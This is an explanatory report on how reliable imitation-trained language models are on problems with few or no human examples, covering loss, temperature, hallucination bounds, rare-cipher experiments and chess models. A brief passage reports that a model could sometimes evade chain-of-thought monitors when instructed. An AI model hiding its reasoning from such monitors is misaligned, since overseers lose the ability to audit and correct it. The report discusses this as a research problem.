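# How reliable models trained on human examples are when no human solution exists

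## How imitation training works and what counts as a problem without examples

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, adjusting the program until it assigns high probability to what people wrote. This process is called imitation training in this report. Imitation works best on subjects people have written a lot about, such as school arithmetic and common programming tasks. Other subjects rarely appear in the training text, and some questions have no answer there because nobody has found one.

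Companies now use models on such questions too. OpenAI has given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. How much to trust the results depends on what models trained by imitation can do without examples to imitate, and on how people check the answers.

### Predicting the next token

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) reports about 1.1 tokens per word in the training text of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Training then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave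 to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred.

Here is a short sentence with invented probabilities:

| Token | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to it | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Minus the logarithm | 2.30 | 4.61 | 0.22 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

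The penalties add up to about 12.2, and the average over six tokens is 2.04. Most of it comes from "capital" and "Australia", which a human reader could hardly have guessed either. For a text of T tokens the general formula is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t).

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log probabilities to maximise.

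Teaching slides from UT Austin describe one training step in a 96-layer network. The network converts tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), multiplies them by matrices in each layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss, or prediction error, to compute how much each weight (an adjustable number) contributed to it. Training adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The text supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to mark the answers.

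A model could lower its loss by memorising, so developers also measure the loss on text left out of the training data. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, under the name log-perplexity, as a common yardstick for the industry. The Free Press Journal reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, and newer models have gone below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so these figures are weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

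Pachocki also links the measure to unsolved problems, saying that OpenAI began to get answers to long-standing mathematical questions after it moved to a model at about 0.76. This is a company's description of its own model, and it does not separate the effect of better prediction from the effect of any later training.

### What a perfect imitator would do

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 1,000 times in the training text, with nothing around them to show who is writing. The next word is Canberra 700 times, Sydney 250 times and Melbourne 50 times. The model with the lowest possible loss gives the three cities probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and its average loss on the city's name is 0.75. A model that gave Canberra 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would be more useful to a reader, but its average loss would be 1.40, because its loss is large whenever the text says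 Sydney or Melbourne.

A perfect imitator gives each answer, right or wrong, as often as human writers do. Training cannot reduce the loss below the remaining 0.75, because the writers disagree with each other. Real text also has a minimum loss. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki does not expect a loss of zero to be possible and does not know what the minimum is.

The proportions depend on context. In the index of an atlas, nearly everyone gives Canberra as Australia's capital, so a perfect imitator would too. This is one reason the wording of a question can change the quality of the answer. Context helps much less with an unsolved problem. After the statement of a famous conjecture, people have written partial results, failed proofs and remarks that nobody knows whether it is true, and a perfect imitator would write more of these. The text contains no correct proof to reproduce, so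 a model that produces one must build it from things it learned while predicting other text.

Even small, old models produce sentences that aren't in their training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues compared generated text with the training data and found that 74% of Transformer-XL's sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. They also found that GPT-2 had copied passages of more than 1,000 words, and suspected that this happens mostly with passages that occur many times in the data. Their tests concerned the form of sentences, and a sentence with a new form can still be false.

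Writers disagree about how much the training objective explains. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that prediction describes how a model was made, not how it works inside, much as evolution shaped human brains for reproduction without making every thought be about reproduction. It cites an Anthropic study of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers found that the model compares lengths by rotating curves in a six-dimensional space, which is nothing like consulting a table of word frequencies. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the objective more weight in explaining behaviour. They expect it to affect even tasks such as arithmetic, where the probability of a phrase should not matter. The two positions are compatible, because a model may contain a real procedure for a task and still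 carry it out less reliably where the training text gave it little practice.

### Temperature and the most probable answer

A trained model produces probabilities, and software then uses them to choose a token. The usual way to control how often it chooses less probable tokens is a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In the Australian example, Canberra stays at 70% at temperature 1, rises to 88% at 0.5, and falls to 54% at 2. At temperature zero, the limiting case, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the answer is Canberra every time.

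At temperature zero, an imitator can outdo the people it copied. A writer drawn at random from the thousand is right 70% of the time, while the imitator is always right. The gap widens over long answers. If a proof has twenty steps, nine writers in ten get each step right, and slips are independent, an imitator at temperature 1 gets through all twenty steps about 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power). At temperature zero it makes no mistakes, though it has learned only from people who make them.

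The advantage depends on what kind of errors people make. Idiosyncratic errors differ from person to person, so pooling many answers outvotes them. When many people share the same error, pooling preserves or strengthens it. If 600 of the thousand writers had put Sydney, an imitator at temperature zero would write Sydney every time and do worse than a writer picked at random.

Low temperature has limits even without shared errors. The model chooses one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable whole answer. Users also can't always set the temperature. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026.

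### How developers make present models

No leading model of 2026 is trained only by imitation. The companies that make these models publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase of next-token prediction, or pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then train on another 100 billion tokens, which the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It is also imitation training, but on a narrower set of examples, namely good answers to requests.

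In many systems, human feedback comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this procedure. Olmo 3 was trained with a method that takes less compute and learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, developers often skip the preference stage for reasoning models.

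The last stage is reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, and training rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check. The verifier, which decides whether an answer is right, may be a test, a program, a person, another model or a proof checker. Unlike next-token prediction, which rewards a model for writing what people write, training with a sound verifier rewards a correct answer even if no person ever wrote it. *What Broke & Why* holds that this kind of training only reshapes attempts a model already makes, but this is disputed.

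For the largest Olmo 3 model, the prediction phases took about 47 days and everything after them took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. McCoy, Yao and colleagues guessed in 2023 that the longer phase does more to shape a model, but they were writing about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and days of computing are only a rough guide to influence. A fact in Mint's summary of Pachocki's post counts against that guess. Step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without changing its log-perplexity.

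The details that large companies disclose fit the same outline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions extensive training after the prediction phase and paid workers who select preferred answers. It also lists text generated by other models among the training data, as Ettinger and colleagues do for Olmo 3. Current models therefore partly imitate the output of earlier models, and can pick up human mistakes through it.

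### Four grades of scarcity

People often call a problem "new" to a model without saying how new. At one extreme, the training data already contains the problem and its solution, such as an exam question that somebody posted online with its answer. A model can then score well on a test by recalling the answers, without being able to do the task. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which leaked test problems made meaningless rewards work as well as real ones, and they removed such overlaps from the data for their own reinforcement learning experiments.

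More often the problem is a new instance, meaning that the training text lacks its solution but contains many solved problems of the same kind. One example is a new sentence in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. People use rot-13 to hide spoilers in online forums, so the method appears many times in the training text. Other kinds of problem are much less familiar. McCoy, Yao and colleagues estimate that rot-2, which moves each letter two places and is no harder, is about 60 times rarer in internet text. Most standard tests of language models seem to use the more familiar kinds. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that overlap in word frequencies between the training text and a test predicts scores on many widely used tests, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence about problems that nobody has solved.

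Scarcity is more severe when the methods are known but nobody has combined them as the problem requires. The Riemann hypothesis may be a case. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread, and it was an open problem until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He dates the breakthrough to 15 November, when several existing methods came together, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report. No training text contained the proof, but it could be checked by machine. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers to certify it as correct, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Before the proof, nobody could have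 said with confidence whether the problem needed a new combination of methods or a wholly new one, and this is often unclear until an open problem is solved.

In the most extreme cases, neither a solution nor a recognised method exists. One such problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is verifying the intentions of a system that can hide its reasoning from its overseers. Developers now rely partly on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when told to, and OpenAI concluded that the field needs auditing methods that go beyond reading this text. A model asked to invent such a method has no worked example to imitate and no proof checker to test whether the method would work.

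## Rare facts and rare ciphers: how the number of examples affects accuracy

A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them, so a model can reliably give the right date only if its training text includes it. This makes birthdays a simple case of how scarce examples affect accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

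### How many facts the training text lacks

The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, predicts roughly how often the missing birthdays will come up. The chance that the next observation is something new is about equal to the share of observations so far that are of items seen exactly once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next mention is of someone whose birthday is not yet in the text is then about 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

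We can see why this works by treating any one of the 10,000 mentions as the last. It would be new to a reader of the other 9,999 only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 mentions. The next mention, if it comes from the same kind of source, should therefore be new about 20% of the time. The estimate counts mentions, so famous people weigh more, and the share of all people whose birthdays are missing could be much larger than 20%.

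### A lower bound on false answers

A hallucination is a plausible false statement from a model. Nearly every language model gives every possible string at least a tiny probability, so it will hallucinate occasionally however it is trained. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate at which facts are missing from its training text, which is 20% in the example.

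Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Imitation training pushes a model towards calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as in the example of Australia's capital.

The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N the number of examples, m the smallest number of wrong answers a question can have, and δ a measure of how far the model is from calibration. With probability at least 99%,

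error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the formula with s at 20% and δ at zero gives a minimum error rate of 18.9% for a billion examples and 15.3% for ten million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, although the Good–Turing estimate is already fairly accurate at that size. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds s, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

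The number of facts a model has seen only once indicates how many other facts it has never seen. The result does not mean that the model gets those single-example facts wrong, and it may remember them perfectly.

The bound follows from a more general result about telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. To use a language model as the judge, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, then

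rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − V/E − δ.

The model gives each error that the judge accepts a probability above 1/E, so if the judge accepts many errors, the model also generates them often. If valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model places about a tenth of its probability on rejected statements. Few of the possible statements are valid, so most of that tenth goes to errors. For birthdays that the text lacks, a judge can do no better than chance and misjudges half the items, so the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

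The assumptions are strict. The training text contains no false statements, each question has one right answer written in one way, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail. The facts must also be arbitrary, with each answer drawn at random and independently of the others. *Innovation* (2026) restates the corresponding condition in the 2023 proof: given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In a weaker version, each statement's probability may differ from the average by a limited factor. *Innovation* also notes that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative when the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one makes a further assumption about how the probabilities are spread.

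The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, so it doesn't cover most mathematics. A model that has learned to add doesn't have to guess the sum of two long numbers, even if that sum appears nowhere in its training text.

### Saying "I don't know"

The 2025 bound assumes that the training text sometimes contains the answer "I don't know", and a calibrated model gives that answer about as often as the text does. A model can avoid the bound by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but it then says so more often than the people it learned from, so it is no longer calibrated and δ is large. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it imitates human text poorly.

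Hallucination at this rate is therefore unavoidable only for models that imitate well and have had no other training. Reinforcement learning can make a model less calibrated, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage. But later training does not necessarily teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that declines. They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns none and a mistake loses nine, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

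### Three predictions about tasks that follow a rule

When a task follows a rule, a model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to any example, however rare. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would instead be more accurate on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and more accurate when the correct answer is probable text. They also expected probable inputs to help, but less than probable answers.

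Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher, only one plain message fits a given coded message, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message, and P(output), how likely the message is as ordinary English, should make no difference. A trained model's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose the coded message ends in "bjy", which is "owl" in rot-13, and the model's estimate of P(input | output) is only 99 times higher for "owl" than for "own", which would be "bja". If "own" is a thousand times more common at that point in the sentence, multiplying the two ratios gives "own" a probability of about 91%. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake, decoding "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

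When a task is rare in the training text, the model has fewer examples from which to learn P(input | output). Its estimates are then less precise, and its answers depend more on the ordinary probability of the output words.

### The same cipher with a different shift

Decoding a shift cipher takes only counting. Here is the word "lemon" in rot-13, which is common online, and in rot-2, which is rare:

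| Plain letter | l | e | m | o | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In rot-13 | y | r | z | b | a |
| In rot-2 | n | g | o | q | p |

Decoding rot-13 means counting back thirteen places from each letter, continuing from z after reaching a. Y becomes l, r becomes e, and b passes a and becomes o. Decoding rot-2 uses the same method but requires counting back only two places, so n becomes l and g becomes e. Rot-13 is more convenient in one way, because it is the only shift in a 26-letter alphabet for which encoding and decoding are the same operation.

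McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode ordinary news sentences written in each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and at least half in rot-13. These three shifts appear most often in a large sample of web text. GPT-4 scored below 3% on each of the other 22, including 2% on rot-2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the rot-13 sentences and none in any other shift.

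Accuracy does not follow frequency exactly. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the sample, but GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than the sample, but they could not check because OpenAI has not published that text.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

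| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Convert a sentence to Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain number pairs that fit it. The other formula has no particular use. For x = 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the conversion, but it gave 457.6 for the other formula, where the correct result is 490.2. A further test used different starting numbers for each formula so that the correct answers were the same. GPT-4 scored 44% on the conversion and still 0% on the rare formula.

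Sorting tasks also tested this explanation. Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in web text as its reverse. For numbers, writers mention descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4's accuracy on the two was nearly equal, at 80% and 82%. If sorting backwards were hard in itself, the accuracy gap between alphabetical and reverse order should have appeared with numbers too.

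Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a related case, in which the model must follow an altered version of a familiar rule. Python, a programming language, numbers list items from 0, so in the list red, green, blue, item 1 is green. A researcher can ask the model what a program would do if Python counted from 1, which would make item 1 red. According to McCoy and colleagues' summary of the work, models reliably did worse under the altered rules. An altered rule conflicts with the usual one, whereas the numbers in a linear formula have no usual values to conflict with. McCoy and colleagues therefore treat altered rules as one case of the wider effect of rarity.

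### Probable and improbable answers

To test how the answer affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the sentences. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with grammatical but unlikely ones, and shuffled the words of the altered sentences to make the least probable set. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 53% at putting a reversed list of words back in order, and from 83% to 28% at decoding Pig Latin. The drop was smaller for forming acronyms, from 76% for common words to 67% for rare ones.

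The wrong answers also fit the explanation. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence so that it was still grammatical but odd, both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the right one, turning "chanted" into "changed", for example. In rot-10, a cipher GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Because it got little usable information from the coded letters, its answers depended almost entirely on how probable the English text was. A few errors apparently came instead from the mention of a cipher in the instructions, which led the models to put words about codes and decryption into sentences on quite different subjects.

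The tests ran at temperature zero, so random sampling cannot account for these mistakes.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, repeated the work with three more models, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Accuracy was significantly higher when the answer was more probable in all but two combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini on shift ciphers, where it decoded none, and Claude 3 on acronyms, which it formed about equally well whether the resulting words were common or rare. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but it still did noticeably better at rot-13 than at neighbouring shifts.

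The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks. The clear exception was birthdays, where all five models did much better when the person's name was more probable in text. Although a model can apply a rule to a name it has rarely seen, it can't work out the person's birthday from the name.

All these models had some further training after learning to predict text, so the results don't test imitation alone. McCoy and colleagues also accept that other ways of learning from text statistics would probably produce the same effects.

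### What training for reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early test of whether reinforcement learning removes these effects. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version of o1 on many of the same tasks.

The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i and decode less probable sentences in rot-13 and rot-12. It again did better on the common versions. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes wrote far more intermediate text for the rare version, as with acronyms.

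The probability of the answer still mattered a great deal. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The relative effect was smaller for o1, which was about twice as accurate on probable sentences as on improbable ones, while GPT-4 was about four times as accurate. o1 was much better than GPT-4 at decoding improbable sentences, but it still got more than half of the least probable ones wrong.

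McCoy and colleagues suggest that the effect could arise because a model favours probable words while writing its intermediate steps, or because it favours a chain of steps that leads to a plausible-looking answer. They mention letting models run programs as a possible remedy. A few lines of code can decode any shift equally well, provided the model writes them correctly and copies the result unchanged.

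### Limited computation and tokenisation

These failures may have causes besides scarce examples. A model reads tokens instead of letters, so tasks that depend on spelling may be hard for it whatever the training text contains. It also does a limited amount of calculation before producing each token, and a task with many steps may need more.

Tokenisation causes some errors, but it cannot explain most of the differences between common and rare tasks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Current models divide that word into pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, both got over 99% right, and the formula test involved no spelling.

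Limited computation is harder to separate from scarcity, because rare tasks often take many steps too. Shift ciphers help because rot-13 is common but takes more steps than any other shift. A decoder can count in either direction, so even rot-25 takes only one step forward per letter. If limited computation were the only cause of errors, accuracy would be lowest at rot-13. If only familiarity mattered, accuracy would be highest at rot-13 and the other common shifts, and would not generally decline as the number of steps grew.

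Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, ran this comparison on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. They had the models decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. The strings ranged from common words to nonsense, and GPT-4's tokenizer splits each into exactly two tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps increased, and rose again between shifts of 20 and 25, where counting forward takes fewer steps. It also jumped at a shift of 13, so both explanations are partly right. Separately, GPT-4's accuracy varied between 26% and 70% depending on the probability of the answer.

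GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts until it worked step by step, which raised its average over all shifts to 32%. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, it was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic, so a shortage of computation cannot explain its failures with letters. But the number version also removes the need to know the alphabet and to write an improbable string, so it doesn't show which of these caused the failures.

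In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4's accuracy at counting words was also more closely related to how common the correct number was than to how large it was. For example, counting to 30 takes more work than counting to 29, but people write 30 far more often. McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with rarer ones just above and below them, so that the average list length was the same. Models were much more accurate when the answer was a common number.

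The effect of limited computation is clearer in tests where every problem is equally new. For *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 200 random grammars, each a list of rules for building strings of symbols. One rule might let S stand for A followed by B, and another might let A stand for the symbol t43. The model has to decide whether the rules can produce a given string. Because the grammars are random, it is extremely unlikely that any appeared in training text, and the researchers could vary a problem's size without making it less familiar.

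Most of the models Petty and colleagues tested did well with small grammars and short strings. As the number of rules that combine symbols approached 500, every model's score fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the best overall score, 70.4%. The researchers tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so these scores are too old to describe the leading models of late 2026.

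The scores declined because the models did not do the extra computation that longer strings require. Standard methods for this problem need work that grows with the cube of the string's length. As the strings grew longer, the models wrote more intermediate text at first, but the amount peaked at roughly a tenth of what the researchers allowed and then fell. The GPT-4.1 models, whose intermediate text is visible, stopped deriving longer strings from the rules and relied on superficial clues such as length.

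Petty and colleagues also trained two small open models on examples from the test, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. This is some evidence against the explanation that the models had simply seen too few examples. But the examples gave only the correct yes-or-no answers, and the models had at most four billion parameters. Training a larger model on complete derivations might work better.

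### Easy problems with different numbers

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) instead held the difficulty constant in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They used a puzzle about a girl named Alice, which gives the number of brothers and sisters she has and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, he has seven, because Alice is his sister too. They changed only the two numbers, keeping each at seven or below, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

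None of the usual explanations fits this well. All versions need the same steps, so differences in computation are unlikely. To check whether the models had trouble with tokens, arithmetic or family relations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on these, and their accuracy varied little with the numbers. The researchers conclude that the models do not reliably recognise the versions as the same problem. They did not count how often each version occurs in training text, so the result does not show that rarity determines which numbers cause trouble.

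On a version of the problem about male and female friends, reasoning models scored higher on average than conventional ones, but many models' scores still changed a lot when the numbers in the problem changed. These included models trained only to imitate written reasoning and models also trained with reinforcement learning. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less. The paper is inconsistent about o3-mini, listing it among the unstable models in the introduction but among the stable ones in the detailed results.

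DeepSeek-R1 solved about 80% of the problems from a demanding 2024 mathematics competition and 59% of the puzzles about friends. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 73% on the competition and less than 1% on the puzzles. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer does not necessarily help, because the conventional models' answers clustered on wrong numbers in the versions they did badly on.

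The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on many examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that puzzle, but it still did poorly on a closely related one that includes both Alice and her brother Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the original puzzle became public, showed the same pattern without this extra training. The researchers suspect that its training data included the puzzle, but a month is a short time for that, and they had no access to the data.

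## Chess and Go: models that play better than the people they copied

On rare ciphers and simple family puzzles, language models made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. But in chess, a program that learns only by imitating weak players can become stronger than all of them. Researchers can compare such a program with the players it copied because chess players have ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose.

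### Whether prediction takes more ability than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model trained to imitate people can become more capable than they are, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiplies them. A model reading from left to right is given the product, 8,633, first. To predict the next numbers, it has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to do this with large primes.

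Scientific papers are a more ordinary example. Researchers report what they measured, but a model that predicts their results section well has to anticipate how the experiment turned out. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make, because predicting a person's slip takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who correctly guesses and performs a character's errors, which doesn't make her equally prone to them.

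If Yudkowsky is right, a model's loss can keep falling after the model becomes more able than the people who wrote its training text. Several commenters on his post, *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, accepted this but doubted that it says much about real models. One objected that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function favours in principle. Another saw no reason to expect networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, to predict that well. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that AIs can't learn abilities beyond those of the writers because imitation would never require them.

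A model that can analyse positions better than the player it copies might still play no better. Predicting a weak chess player's moves perfectly might require that greater ability, but at temperature 1 such a model would still make the player's blunders just as often. To play better than the player, the program would have to choose differently among the moves it predicts.

### When the most common move is the right one

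Suppose that in one position players choose the right move 40% of the time and each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that plays each move as often as people do is right 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right move rises to 73%. At 0.25 it reaches 98%, and at zero the model always plays the right move.

Most players get this position wrong, but the right move only has to be more common than any single wrong move.

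Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word transcendence for a model that scores higher than the best of the people who produced its data. They prove that a faithful copy cannot do this if each of the k players is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The copy's average score is then the mean of the players' scores, and a mean is never higher than the highest value:

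score of the copy = (1/k) · Σ score of player i ≤ score of the best player.

If three players find the right move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, for example, the copy finds it 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the copy can outperform the best player at low temperatures if and only if it does so when it always chooses the most probable move.

The players may also be good at different things. Imagine ten players who face positions with twenty legal moves. Each knows the right move in a different tenth of the positions and picks at random in the rest, so each is right 14.5% of the time. In any position, one player always plays the right move and the other nine each play it one time in twenty. The right move therefore makes up 14.5% of the moves played there, while each wrong move makes up 4.5%. At temperature zero the model plays the most common move, so it is right in every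 position.

### Chess models trained on weak players' games

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on games from the free chess site Lichess. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from players rated up to 1000, and two other models had rating caps of 1300 and 1500. These are not strong players, since the average rating on Lichess was 1525 and only 5% of players were below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020).

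The models learned only by imitation, predicting the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues also report a rating of about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 scores about 93% against one rated 1000. At high temperatures, neither model beat the rating cap on its training data, as the theory predicts.

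Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by ChessFormer 1000 to see where the improvement came from. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after the moves the model would choose at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

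The average gain per move was only about two percentage points, but in some positions it was more than five. A weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and lose it with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can change many results. The model was still far from the ideal case above, since even at the lowest temperature it played Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time.

ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with extra random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500 and 2000. They measured how widely players' choices were spread in common positions and found that variety fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. This is consistent with their explanation, but the measurement mainly covers openings and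 endgames, because most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data. The two successful models also ended at similar levels despite their different caps, so part of the limit may come from the network, which was small and was not given the board position.

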